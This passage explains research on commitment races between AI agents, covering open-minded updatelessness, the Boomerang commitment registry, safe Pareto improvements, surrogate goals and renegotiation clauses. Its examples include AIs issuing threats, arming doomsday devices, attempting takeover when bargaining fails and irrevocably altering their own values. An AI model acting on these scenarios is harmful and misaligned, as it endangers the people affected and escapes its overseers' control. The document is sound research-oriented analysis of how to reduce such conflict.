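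If she decides that *c* should have been 5%, driving straight would have averaged −0.5, which beats the −1 for swerving, so she keeps going and crashes. She does this even though she can work out that the predictor must be crazy, since a normal one would have foreseen her policy and swerved. An ordinary agent would compare −1 with −10 and swerve. So an open-minded agent is still willing to accept a disaster to follow a policy that looked good beforehand.

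The word "crazy" covers irrational opponents, predictors that wrongly expected Alice to swerve, and predictors that prefer crashing to giving way. Macé and colleagues think the more realistic cases involve an opponent that has committed itself based on a principle of fairness Alice hasn't thought of.

In the pie game, refusing 0.2 is the better policy for A only if B is more than 70% likely to foresee the refusal. So if an open-minded A had never thought of counterparts that commit regardless, it would accept 0.2 only if it decided that their prior probability should have been above 30%.

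### Optimal but exploitable

Macé and colleagues claim that the open-minded policy is optimal ex ante, by which they mean that it had the highest expected value before the game began, according to the beliefs Alice now thinks she should have had then.

The policy can still be exploited. A normal predictor can foresee that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, so it drives straight to give her the idea. She then gets −1 against an opponent that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that, in general, no policy can be both optimal in their sense and immune to this kind of exploitation. They also define a variant of open-mindedness in which the agent doesn't revise its policy if doing so would make it exploitable. Under this variant, Alice always drives straight in this game, which gives her an average of −5 if she thinks the types were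 equally likely. They prefer the original version, even though it can be exploited.

Whether Alice gains from being open-minded depends on how accurate her revised prior is. If she swerves, she does 1 worse against each normal predictor and 9 better against each crazy one than if she hadn't. If 30% of predictors are crazy, swerving gives her an average of −1 instead of −3. But if only 2% are crazy and she swerves because she mistakenly thinks half are, she averages −1, while a closed-minded agent would average −0.2.

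There is no agreed method for setting such a prior. Giving each type an equal chance is simple, but Macé and colleagues call it unrealistic. They think it is slightly more realistic for Alice to consider what evolutionary processes might have produced her counterparts. Another approach, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the relative probabilities of the old possibilities fixed when an agent discovers a new one. It doesn't determine how likely the new possibility is, and some philosophers object that a discovery can change those relative probabilities.

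A commenter objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value in ordinary Chicken. If Alice is confident that her opponent is rational and hasn't committed yet, she wants her commitment to be as firm as possible. If she doubts her picture of the world, she can assign some probability from the start to being wrong about it. The authors agreed that this might prevent some bad commitments. But Alice still has to decide what to do when a vague worry becomes a specific possibility, and they think she should then defer to her better-informed self.

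### Learning which prior to use

An agent can consider every relevant possibility and still commit foolishly because it gave them absurd probabilities. Macé and colleagues left this problem largely for future work, though one of the original authors later said they had meant revision to cover it. On this wider view, an agent revises its prior both when it thinks of new possibilities and when it finds better principles for setting priors. It then follows the policy a wiser version of itself would have chosen at the outset. This would avoid the mistake of DiGiovanni's AI, which committed to a fixed idea of wisdom.

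The wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Abram Demski last edited in May 2026, is broader still and covers any approach that allows some changes in probabilities without updating fully on evidence.

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) argues that an agent needs some revision of this kind to learn at all. (UDT stands for updateless decision theory.) Demski starts from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which a reliable predictor flips a fair coin. On tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays, because a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average before the coin landed.

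Suppose the predictor comes back every week with the same request, always about the same coin flip. By the same reasoning, the updateless agent pays every time. After two years it has given away over $10,000 for the sake of a world in which the coin landed heads, although it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

Some readers were happy to go on paying, and Demski came to think that another example made the point better. In this example, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance to a world run by lizards, who richly reward agents for updating in the ordinary way. The agent actually lives on Earth, but it judges policies by its prior, so it refuses the predictor's deal in order to please the lizards, and no amount of evidence about Earth changes its mind. Agents need broad priors to learn, and a broad prior will include many strange worlds like this one. Similarly, an AI whose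 early beliefs gave too much weight to rivals who reward stubbornness might go on rejecting unequal offers long after learning that no such rivals exist.

A commenter suggested that these strange worlds should largely cancel out, since for every world that rewards some behaviour, another might punish it. Demski admitted that he had overstated the problem but doubted that everything would cancel. Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary agent could also go wrong if it gave a high prior to a god who rewards people after death for not eating apples. Demski replied that agents that update can deal with such beliefs in ways that updateless agents can't.

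One remedy Demski considers is for an agent to judge policies by the beliefs it held at some earlier date, and to keep moving that date forward. Such an agent would eventually stop paying the predictor. He doesn't insist on this rule, and his main argument concerns uncertainty about which prior is right. Suppose designers want to give an AI the human prior but have only narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and use that one. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they should use.

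In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one critic objected that there is no general way to tell a safe revision from an unsafe one. Other agents might punish an agent for changing its mind about which beliefs it endorses, just as Alice penalises Bob for looking at her program. Demski was willing to assume that they don't, as long as the resulting theory still behaved fairly sanely if they did. He also suggested paying the predictor only a limited number of times, to get some of the benefit of each approach. The critic answered that in any single decision an agent either uses a piece of information or doesn't. An AI can follow Demski's suggestion across many small bargains, but not when it makes one irrevocable demand.

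### Racing to change what others think of

Demski's argument gives an agent a reason to replace a bad prior, but no way to recognise a change that a rival has engineered. Kokotajlo had raised this problem in 2023 in the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*.

Kokotajlo asked what would happen if every agent followed the policy that would have been best from its reconstructed prior. Those priors change as agents think of new possibilities, and agents can influence one another's. Suppose B commits to a strategy so odd that A has never considered it. When A finds out, it revises its prior to include such strategies, perhaps with a substantial probability. The best policy from the revised prior may be to do what B wants. B can foresee this, so it has a reason to commit to the odd strategy, as do other agents. They would then race to commit in order to change which possibilities others consider.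 Kokotajlo called this "literally the commitment races problem".

The proposal also requires an agent to set aside what it has observed but keep what it has worked out by reasoning. Kokotajlo doubted that observation and reasoning are so distinct. He had written his 2019 post after realising, in conversation with Demski, that going updateless would not solve the problem, because real agents have to build up their hypotheses and priors gradually. He thought it plausible that a reconstructed prior is harder to influence than ordinary beliefs. If agent A has already considered the kind of thing agent B does, A's prior does not change. But he wanted to see in more detail how much of the problem this would solve.

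The authors replied that Kokotajlo was describing the exploitation they had already acknowledged, and that they didn't see why it was objectionable. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start, they argued, she would have wanted to swerve, and normal predictors would have exploited that too, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of someone who gives in to threats, is threatened as a result, and ends up wishing they had never been born.

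The authors also argued that other agents have an incentive to make Alice aware only of things she would have wanted to know at the outset. They saw the main benefit as removing a reason to stay ignorant. Otherwise, an agent might commit based on a "dumb" prior because it believes that thinking further is dangerous. They agreed that nobody knows how to set a prior over logical facts, but said that every theory that relies on one has this problem.

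These replies do limit what a manipulator can achieve. Driving straight at Alice works only if she decides that her prior for crazy predictors should have been above 10%. If she decides on 5%, she keeps going, and a normal predictor that foresees this will swerve. The trick also can't surprise her a second time.

The argument about incentives is weaker when a rival controls which possibilities Alice discovers. Suppose she considers every type of predictor she knows about equally likely. If she knows only of normal and crazy predictors, she puts the chance of a crazy one at 1/2 and swerves. If she also knew of nine other types, all of which swerve against a firm opponent, she would put it at 1/11 and drive straight. She would want to know about all eleven types, but learning about only the crazy one makes her easier to exploit.

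The model also fixes the share of crazy predictors, whereas agents in a commitment race can choose to become crazy. As the commenter who objected to revocable commitments pointed out, a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one that committed first. If agents like Alice usually give way, more of their rivals will commit in advance, so Alice should have had a higher prior for such rivals, and giving way looks like the right policy. If agents like Alice usually stand firm, few rivals will commit in advance and a low prior is correct. Open-mindedness doesn't determine which of these situations arises.

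Kokotajlo's objection succeeds against the idea that open-mindedness would end commitment races, but the proposal did not include that claim. The objection does not refute the proposal's narrower claim that open-mindedness can undo commitments made in ignorance. Kokotajlo himself found it plausible that open-minded agents would at least do better than simple consequentialists.

### The Boomerang protocol

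An agent may have thought of every relevant possibility and still commit because it hasn't yet heard that its rival has already committed. It just needs time to find out. The Boomerang protocol provides that time by making every commitment tentative for a fixed period. In the game of Chicken, the steering wheel that a driver throws out of the window would fly back like a boomerang, giving the driver a last chance to catch it.

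Agents commit through a shared registry, which records when each commitment arrived. The registry could be a public digital ledger such as Ethereum, or a powerful international body. Suppose the waiting period is one hour, and agents A and B each want 60% of a pie.

1. At 12:00, A registers a demand for 60%, which will become binding at 1:00.
2. At 12:01, before news of A's demand arrives, B also registers a demand for 60%. It will become binding at 1:01.
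3. By 12:10, both agents have seen the register. They know that their demands add up to 120% and that A was first.
4. Before its own deadline, each agent submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw its demand. Because B's deadline comes later, B may make its decision depend on A's. B chooses to withdraw if A keeps its demand, and otherwise to keep its own. A chooses to keep.
5. After the deadlines, both agents reveal their decisions. The registry makes A's demand binding and cancels B's.

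A gets 60% and B gets 40%, whereas two immediately binding commitments would have led to a fight. The table of B's payoffs shows why B would make its decision conditional. B gets −0.5 from a fight, and A and B split evenly if both withdraw.

| B's decision | If A keeps its demand | If A withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Withdraw | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Withdraw only if A keeps | 0.4 | 0.6 |

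The conditional decision is never worse for B than the alternatives. A can work this out, so it keeps its demand and expects 0.6.

The original pie game, with its demands of 0.8, would also become less destructive. Both agents would register their demands immediately, since they could still withdraw. If each were equally likely to be first, each would average 0.5 with no fights, compared with 0.41 when each commits 30% of the time. But if one agent were always faster, it would get 0.8 every time. It could also register a demand for 0.95 and expect its rival to take the remaining 0.05. The other side has the same incentive to ask for more when it faces a program that backs down when demands clash.

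B could reject this and keep its demand unconditionally, because it hopes A will back down or wants a reputation for ruthlessness. The protocol's designer suggests that anonymity, or erasing the identity of ruthless agents, might remove the reputational motive. But full anonymity would also prevent agents from building good reputations, and if ruthless agents kept getting new identities, every new identity would look suspicious.

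### New races before the deadline

A waiting period could only postpone the race. If A could end the period early, it would do so as soon as it had registered its demand, and B would try to do the same. The protocol therefore gives every commitment the same waiting period, which nobody can shorten.

The agents might also race to announce their final decisions. If B could prove at 12:20 that it would keep its demand whatever A did, A would do better to withdraw and take 0.4, so A would want to announce first. To prevent this, each agent submits its decision as a hash, a scrambled code that fixes the message without revealing it. The agent adds random text to the message before scrambling it, so that nobody can find the decision by scrambling likely messages and comparing the results. After the deadline, the agent reveals the message, and the registry checks that it matches the hash.

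An agent might still show its rival the original message early. To deter this, the protocol lets anyone cancel a commitment if they can prove before the deadline that they know the decision. If B showed A that it had decided to keep its demand, A could then cancel the demand. Submitting a decision very quickly might also hint that the agent intends to stand firm, so the designer suggests blocking submissions until some way into the waiting period.

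Normally, only the agent with the later deadline can make its decision depend on the other's. If both could, the decisions might depend on each other and the registry might be unable to settle either. The protocol makes an exception so that the agents can improve on their first demands. The designer's example is a game of Chicken in which Bob gets −20 for swerving, which damages his car, and Alice gets 10 for driving straight. During the waiting period, Bob offers a new commitment under which both stop, he publicly admits that she is braver, and he pays her 1. Alice would then get 11 and Bob −1. Bob's new commitment becomes binding after Alice's deadline, so he has to let her make her earlier decision depend on it.

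This exception creates another contest. Alice may refuse to let her decision depend on Bob's offer, which pressures him to make a better one. If she refuses too late, he may have no time to reply. The designer would therefore add a deadline for new offers and a minimum time before anyone can refuse one. The designer aims to confine the race to the initial registration, after which speed shouldn't matter.

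### Keeping agents inside the registry

The protocol can't work if agents have better ways to commit outside the registry. Suppose A registers its demand at 12:00, and at 12:30 B visibly and irrevocably commits to demanding 60% outside the registry. A's demand is still tentative, so A does best to withdraw it. B overtakes A because the registry forbids immediate commitments like the one B made.

The designer considers getting agents to use the registry the hardest part of the proposal. Committing through it would have to take less effort, use fewer resources or be more credible than committing in other ways. The designer suggests starting with a few of the most important participants, hoping that others will join because everyone else is using the registry. Participants could also penalise those who commit elsewhere, but imposing penalties takes resources, and each participant would prefer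 others to do it. Agents are more likely to accept the rules before they know who will be fastest, because an agent that already has an advantage will want to keep it.

An agent could also get around the secrecy rule by using a proxy. B announces that it will keep its demand and pays a trusted third party to scramble and submit that decision. The third party never reveals the random text it added, so nobody can cancel the commitment by proving that they know the decision. If the third party has a record of keeping its promises, A will still believe B's announcement. The designer leaves this problem open.

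### What the other side would have to verify

Under the Boomerang protocol, A can check the times in the register and whether B's revealed decision matches the code B submitted. Checking that B hasn't committed itself elsewhere is much harder, because B may have many ways to do so and would have to show that it had used none of them.

An open-minded commitment is harder to check because its content depends on what the agent thinks of later. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of an AI that makes its commitments credible by deploying subagents bound to auditable instructions. An auditor could confirm that such a subagent must demand 60%. To check an open-minded commitment, the auditor would also have to predict which new possibilities might occur to the agent and what priors it would then assign.

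This difficulty might lead an open-minded agent to become closed-minded. Macé and colleagues point out that other agents may find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. An agent might also become closed-minded to save computation, or because it expects further thought to give it beliefs or preferences that it doesn't currently endorse.

The two designs help with different conflicts. Two AIs may each lock in a demand for 60% before they can verify the other's commitment, even though they know a clash is possible. Being open-minded wouldn't help them, because they have discovered nothing that would change their priors. A waiting period would help if it lasted longer than verification takes.

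By contrast, a waiting period would not help Kokotajlo's two AIs. They commit to different definitions of bullying and meet many years later, long after any reasonable waiting period would have ended. If they had committed open-mindedly, each could ask whether it would have promised such heavy punishment had it known that other agents hold a different but reasonable idea of fairness. Each would have to build this open-mindedness into its original commitment, because an agent that has irrevocably altered its own values may no longer want to reconsider.

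If two agents have considered every relevant possibility and each still prefers a fight to the other's terms, neither design will prevent one. Agents that bargain without contact, by predicting one another, can't use a shared registry. They could still be open-minded, but their rivals would then have a reason to plan around whatever these agents might think of next.

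## The case for safer conditional commitments instead of slower ones

Waiting periods and open-mindedness both let an agent back out of a demand it has already made. Other proposals let the agent keep its demand but change what happens if that demand conflicts with someone else's. The agent can still insist on 80% of the pie, but a failed negotiation does much less damage, so what it commits to matters more than how long it waits before committing.

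Researchers call such a change a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if nobody ends up worse off no matter what the parties would otherwise have done, so they don't have to agree on how the bargaining would have gone or on what is fair. Kokotajlo's two warring AIs couldn't agree on what was fair.

### Two countries and a desert

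In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want to annex a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission it trusts to bargain well. A commission can demand the desert or leave it to the other country, and it can send either soldiers or only the country's leader. Soldiers can invade a country that has none, so by default both commissions send soldiers. If both demand the desert, the countries fight a devastating war.

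The parliaments can't predict what their commissions will do, but they can change the instructions. Each tells its commission to send only the leader, and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were a war. A parliament could enforce this by paying its commissioners according to the old payoffs. The commissions then face the same strategic problem as before, so they should make the same choices. The table gives Aliceland's payoff first.

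| What the commissions choose | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

If each commission would have demanded the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If both would always have demanded it, the payoff rises from −3 to 1. Both countries gain in either case, so neither parliament needs to know which is closer to the truth.

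Each parliament gives the new instructions only if the other does the same. Otherwise Bobbesia could send its army against a country that had sent only its leader.

To state the definition formally, let *G* be the original game and Π(*G*) the outcome that the representatives reach when they play it. Let *u* give the original players' payoffs. A game *G*′ with new instructions is an SPI on *G* if

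*u*(Π(*G*′)) ≥ *u*(Π(*G*)) with certainty,

where the inequality holds for every player. The improvement is strict if at least one player also has some chance of doing better. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses a more general definition. Let *p* be the list of programs that the agents would follow, and *U*(*p*) their payoffs. An SPI is then a rule *f* for changing the programs such that *U*(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*(*p*) for every *p* in some specified set.

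The certainty in the desert example depends on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that does worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't affect their other choices. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs. The second assumption could fail for human commissioners, who might risk a quarrel between leaders more readily than a war even if they were paid the same in both cases.

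The new instructions don't help a country that gives way, which still gets 0. SPIs of this kind make conflict less harmful, but they don't protect an agent from a successful bully.

The parties to a dispute can sometimes create a harmless substitute for war, which few disputes already have. In a token game, they first bind themselves to take particular real actions depending on the result of a purely symbolic game. They then play that game, for instance by writing moves on slips of paper. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies commitments of this type that others can verify after the fact, which is roughly what a court needs to enforce a contract.

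*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds side payments. In its version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one driver swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this by default, but it produces the largest total, and the drivers can share that total through a payment. This lets them replace every payoff *v* with *v*/2 + 2.5. A crash now gives each driver −2, swerving alone gives 3, and swerving together gives each 4. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves still gets 5. The strategic problem is unchanged because the same formula applies to every payoff.

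### Giving threats a harmless target

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the added goal as a "honeypot".

Suppose A is an AI that runs a hospital network, and B might threaten to shut the hospitals down. A gives its successor a strong new aversion to something harmless, such as anyone printing a certain thousand-digit number. B can now threaten to print the number instead. If the successor refuses B's demand and B carries out the threat, the successor suffers an outcome it strongly dislikes, but the hospitals stay open.

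B will switch to the new threat only if it works about as well as the old one. Suppose B gains 10 if A concedes, and loses 4 if A refuses and B shuts down the hospitals. If A concedes to that threat 60% of the time, B gains 4.4 on average by making it. If B printed the number instead of shutting down the hospitals, it would lose 3.9 rather than 4.

| A's successor concedes to the new threat | B's average from the new threat | B's choice |
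|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 3.05 | Threaten the hospitals |
| 60% | 4.44 | Threaten to print the number |
| 70% | 5.83 | Threaten to print the number, and gain from A's change |

If the successor concedes less often than A did, B goes back to threatening the hospitals. If it concedes more often, it still draws the threat away from the hospitals, but threatening A becomes more profitable, which may lead others to try it. If it concedes 60% of the time, as A did, B switches threats and gains almost nothing, so B has almost no reason to demand more or to make threats it wouldn't have made before. If A loses 10 by conceding and 50 from a shutdown, its average loss falls from 26 to 6, measured by what it originally valued.

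The Center on Long-Term Risk calls a policy like this concession-equivalent. Under it, the target is as likely to concede to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would be slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. An agent could adopt such a policy without changing its values more broadly. But a change of values may be easier for others to verify, and it gives the successor a reason to take the new threat seriously.

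Choosing the right rate is harder when A doesn't know its threateners' costs. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* lists private information as one of two key obstacles, and his *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how costly each threat would be to carry out. The cost might depend on how third parties would react. Suppose some threateners would lose 6 by printing the number. To deflect them, A's successor has to concede slightly more than 65% of the time. But then a threatener whose cost is only 3.9 gets about 5.1, compared with 4.4 before A had a surrogate goal. So A has to leave some threats aimed at the hospitals or make some threateners better off.

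One advantage of a surrogate goal is that the target can adopt it alone. Oesterheld and Conitzer call an improvement unilateral if only one player has to change its representative's instructions. In their example, two robots share a resource. Robot 1 has an incentive to steal from it, so Robot 2 restricts access, which slows both of them down. Robot 1's owner orders it not to steal and sets its other payoffs so that it keeps its preferences about which project the two should work on. Robot 2 then has no reason to restrict access. The robots may still disagree about the project, but whatever they choose, each owner's payoff is at least 1 higher than before.

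### Keeping the demand and changing the fallback

In ordinary bargaining over a resource, the agents can write the improvement into their programs. A renegotiation program adds a clause to the program the agent would otherwise have used. If the other agent's program has no such clause, the agent follows its original program. If both programs have one, each agent still makes its original demand, but if the demands clash, the agents compare proposals for a less destructive outcome and carry it out if the proposals match.

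The Center on Long-Term Risk gives an example in which A and B negotiate over the values they will instil in a successor agent. If they can't agree, each will try to take over. A's original program demands 50% whatever happens. B's program demands 80% and triggers a doomsday device if A refuses. These demands add up to 130%, so B triggers the device.

Now suppose each adds a clause proposing that, after a clash, both attempt a takeover without any doomsday devices.

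1. Each program checks the other and finds a renegotiation clause.
2. A demands 50% and B demands 80%, as they would have done without the clauses.
3. The demands clash, so the programs compare their fallback proposals.
4. The proposals match. Both agents attempt a takeover, and B leaves the device off.

If only one agent had added the clause, or if their proposals had differed, B would have triggered the device. Matching clauses may still lead to a violent struggle for control, but both agents prefer that to the destruction they would otherwise face.

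Adding the clause doesn't weaken B's threat. If A's original program would have given in to doomsday devices, the new version still would, because the clause takes effect only after a clash. This is what the Center means when it says that the agents should bargain as if conflict were as costly as before. Another of its examples is simulated conflict, in which the agents bargain as usual but honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Single combat between champions is an older, similar arrangement.

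### Would each agent add the clause?

Both agents gain if both add a matching clause, but each has to decide for itself whether to add one. An agent might refuse because it fears that willingness to renegotiate will look like weakness. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) sets out conditions under which this fear is unfounded. In its model, each agent picks the program that does best given its own beliefs about the other's program, and those beliefs may be badly wrong.

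In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting for their principals. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and Slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second. Slot 3 is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. Each assistant thinks the other will probably yield, so each insists on its own principal's favourite slot and there is no meeting. If both assistants had committed to accept Slot 3 in case of a clash, each principal would get 1.

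The argument for adding the clause is that it never leaves Alice worse off, whatever program she starts with. If Bob's program has no matching clause, hers does what it would have done anyway, so she loses nothing as long as Bob doesn't treat her worse for having the clause. If Bob's program has a matching clause, she does at least as well as before. DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that an agent that expects to do equally well either way will add the clause.

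But the clauses have to match, and the agents may disagree about which fallback is best. Oesterheld and Conitzer illustrate this with a variation on the desert dispute. The parliaments could agree on another harmless substitute for war, in which Aliceland gets the desert whenever both leaders demand it. Aliceland would prefer this to the original substitute, but Bobbesia would not. If each insists on its own favourite, they again risk war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can still gain by accepting whichever substitute the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In disputes like this one, any such substitute would prevent the war.

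DiGiovanni and colleagues offer a solution that requires less compliance. Each agent's program specifies a set of fallback outcomes the agent would accept, and this set can depend on the other agent's program. If the sets overlap, the agents use a rule to pick an outcome from the overlap that they can't both improve on.

An agent can safely include a fallback for clashes that gives the other side no more than it would have got by giving way completely. In the pie game, the agent that gives way gets 0.2, so A can offer a fallback in which each takes 0.2 and the rest of the pie goes to waste. If A offered 0.4 each instead, B would do better by clashing with A than by giving way, which would encourage B to demand 0.8.

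DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent is willing to accept fallbacks up to this point. If both do, each gets at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. This minimum is 0.2 in the pie game, where a clash would otherwise have given −0.5, and 1 in the scheduling example.

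They also prove that the guarantee can't be much better in general. Even if the agents renegotiate over many rounds and must make some progress in each, they may end up barely above the minimum. This happens if each expects the other to offer almost everything by the last round, and so gives up as little as possible before then.

The value of this guarantee depends on how bad it would be to concede everything. It is valuable to two agents that would both much rather lose the whole pie than see a doomsday device go off, but it offers very little to an agent that thinks a future shaped entirely by its rival's values would be nearly as bad.

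### Why taking part must not raise demands

Making conflict less harmful also gives agents more reason to demand more. Suppose a fallback gives each agent in the pie game 0.2 after a clash. If each still commits 30% of the time, their average payoff rises from 0.41 to 0.473. But an agent that expects the fallback no longer has a reason to hold back, because committing still gets more than waiting if the other agent waits, and both options get 0.2 if the other agent commits. If both agents therefore always commit, each gets 0.2, less than half the original 0.41. The fallback leaves both worse off than that original average once each commits more than about 55% of the time.

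Insurers face the same problem with customers who take more risks because they are insured. An agent that expects its counterpart to behave this way may refuse to take part, so each agent has to show that its demands don't depend on the improvement. The Center on Long-Term Risk is considering two versions of this condition.

Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its counterpart agrees to the improvement. Agreeing therefore doesn't weaken the counterpart's bargaining position.

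Foreknowledge independence requires an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that its counterpart would refuse. An agent can satisfy the first condition but not this one. For example, it might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known that the counterpart would refuse.

The Center has not settled whether foreknowledge independence is necessary, and notes that the precise argument for it is unclear. One reason to want it comes from the pie game. Two agents that always commit because they expect a fallback satisfy participation independence, since each makes its demand without seeing whether the other has taken part. If the other always commits, each also does better by taking part, because it gets 0.2 instead of −0.5. But both do worse than if nobody had thought of the fallback. Foreknowledge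 independence prevents this by requiring the agents to commit only 30% of the time, as they would if they expected no fallback.

### Assumptions that carry the weight

The result of DiGiovanni and colleagues applies to agents that choose their programs simultaneously and know each other's payoffs, but in a commitment race one agent may go first. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports that in unpublished work the core argument did not seem to need simultaneous choice, though the center has not yet checked this precisely. An agent that moves first might also reveal private information by including a renegotiation clause.

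The result also depends on what agents believe about those who refuse to take part. Alice has to be confident that having the clause won't make Bob bargain harder against her. She arguably can be, because she can restrict the fallback to agents that don't respond this way. If Bob bargained harder, he would lose the fallback that made it safe to do so.

The Center describes two weaknesses in this argument. First, Bob may avoid studying Alice's program in detail because he fears she will exploit him for having looked. He might then base his demands on a cruder signal, such as whether she uses SPIs at all, and demand more from everyone who does. Second, the published algorithm offers its fallback even to an agent that has become more aggressive in renegotiation, so such an agent has little to lose. Making the offer conditional seems like a simple fix, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed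 that it works.

Verification may be the most demanding requirement. In the doomsday example, A has to know what B would have demanded if A had had no renegotiation clause. Otherwise A couldn't tell whether B had raised its demand from 60% to 80% because it expected a fallback. In the mathematical model, agents can read each other's programs exactly, so they can check how a program would have responded to a different opponent. Real agents may see only what the program does. Surrogate goals might avoid this difficulty, because others may only need to verify that the agent's goals have changed and that it has full control of the bargaining. The Center lists this as an open question.

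Oesterheld has pointed out a more basic gap in the justification for SPIs. An arrangement that improves on what the agents would do by default may still be worse than something else they could do. In the desert example, the new instructions are better for Aliceland than letting its commission play the original game. But Aliceland's parliament could order the commission to demand the desert with soldiers whatever happens, and it might prefer this if it expects Bobbesia to back down.

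One response, taken by DiGiovanni and colleagues, is to look for a change that improves any program. Under their assumptions, if Aliceland's best plan is an aggressive order, the same order with a renegotiation clause is at least as good. Another response is for the agent to adopt a surrogate goal before considering what other commitments to make. It can then compare the same later choices with and without the surrogate goal, but this works only if it makes the decisions in that order.

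### Committing too soon and too late

These arrangements give agents a reason to be cautious about crude commitments. Suppose B irrevocably orders a subagent to demand 80% and trigger the device if A refuses. If A later offers to renegotiate, the subagent can't accept, even though both sides would gain. With a little more thought, B might have added a clause allowing the subagent to accept such offers, without lowering its demand. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AI systems will probably use SPIs by default, but worries that AIs or the people working with them will make this kind of mistake first.

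Delay can also rule out an SPI, because surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If A's successor already dreads the printed number as much as a hospital shutdown when it decides how hard to bargain, it still wants to avoid the threat and has no reason to become more reckless. If A instead settles its demands first and plans to add the surrogate goal later, it knows while bargaining that the hospitals will be safe, so it can demand more without putting them at risk. Its counterparts may then refuse to redirect their threats.

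Merely planning to adopt surrogate goals can cause this problem. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to have an AI manage their resources in twenty years. If they make many decisions differently before then because they know they will use surrogate goals, adopting those goals no longer leaves their bargaining unchanged.

Renegotiation seems to call for different timing. An agent that binds itself to a mild fallback before choosing its demand is in the same position as the two agents that always commit in the pie game. It would do better to choose its demand as if there were no fallback, then add the fallback clause before the demand becomes irrevocable. But it can't wait indefinitely, because a rival may commit first, or a conflict could break out before either side has a clause in place. Nobody yet knows whether it is harder to give agents a reason to take part when one has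 moved first.

A bias against all binding acts could therefore block safe commitments while allowing dangerous ones. When each agent in the pie game commits 30% of the time, a fallback to 0.2 is worth 0.063 on average to each of them, provided that neither demands more because of it. An agent that felt a penalty of 0.1 for every commitment would refuse to add this fallback, but it would still commit to demanding 0.8 if it thought its rival was less than 20% likely to commit.

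Exempting safeguards from the bias would avoid this, but adopting a surrogate goal early also requires care. If A's successor concedes to threats 70% of the time when A would have conceded 60%, every threatener that learns of this has more reason to target the successor, and A may no longer be able to change the successor's values.

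## What a cautious agent loses to a less cautious one

Two agents that are both cautious about committing do better than two that aren't. But a developer can't count on its rivals to be equally careful, and a common objection to caution is that less careful agents will exploit it. In the pie game, how much a lone cautious agent loses depends almost entirely on how its rival responds to knowing that it is cautious.

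### When only one agent holds back

Suppose Alice never commits and Bob commits with probability *b*. Alice gets 0.5 if Bob waits and 0.2 if he commits, so she averages 0.5 − 0.3*b*. The table compares this with the original game, in which each agent commits 30% of the time.

| | Bob commits | They fight | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is cautious | 30% | 9% | 0.41 | 0.41 |
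| Alice always waits, but Bob doesn't know | 30% | never | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Alice always waits, and Bob knows | always | never | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Alice loses nothing by being cautious if Bob doesn't know that she is. When Bob commits 30% of the time, she does equally well by committing or waiting, because the fights she avoids by waiting make up for the larger shares she gives up. If Bob knows she is cautious, she loses 0.21, entirely because he commits more often. She loses 0.03 for every ten percentage points by which he raises his rate of committing.

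Conflict disappears in both cases, and the pair's combined payoff rises from 0.82 to 1. Someone who cared equally about Alice and Bob would therefore welcome Alice's caution even when Bob knows about it. Alice's developer might not, especially since Bob has no reason to limit his demand to 0.8. If he is sure she will take whatever is left, he can demand 0.95 and leave her 0.05.

Caution can also make Alice better off while Bob takes the larger share. In an earlier example, each agent thought the other was 20% likely to commit, so both committed and both got −0.5. If Alice alone had counted a penalty of 0.2 against committing, she would have committed only if she thought Bob was less than 10% likely to commit. She would therefore have waited and received 0.2. Bob would have got four times as much, but Alice would still have been 0.7 better off than when both committed.

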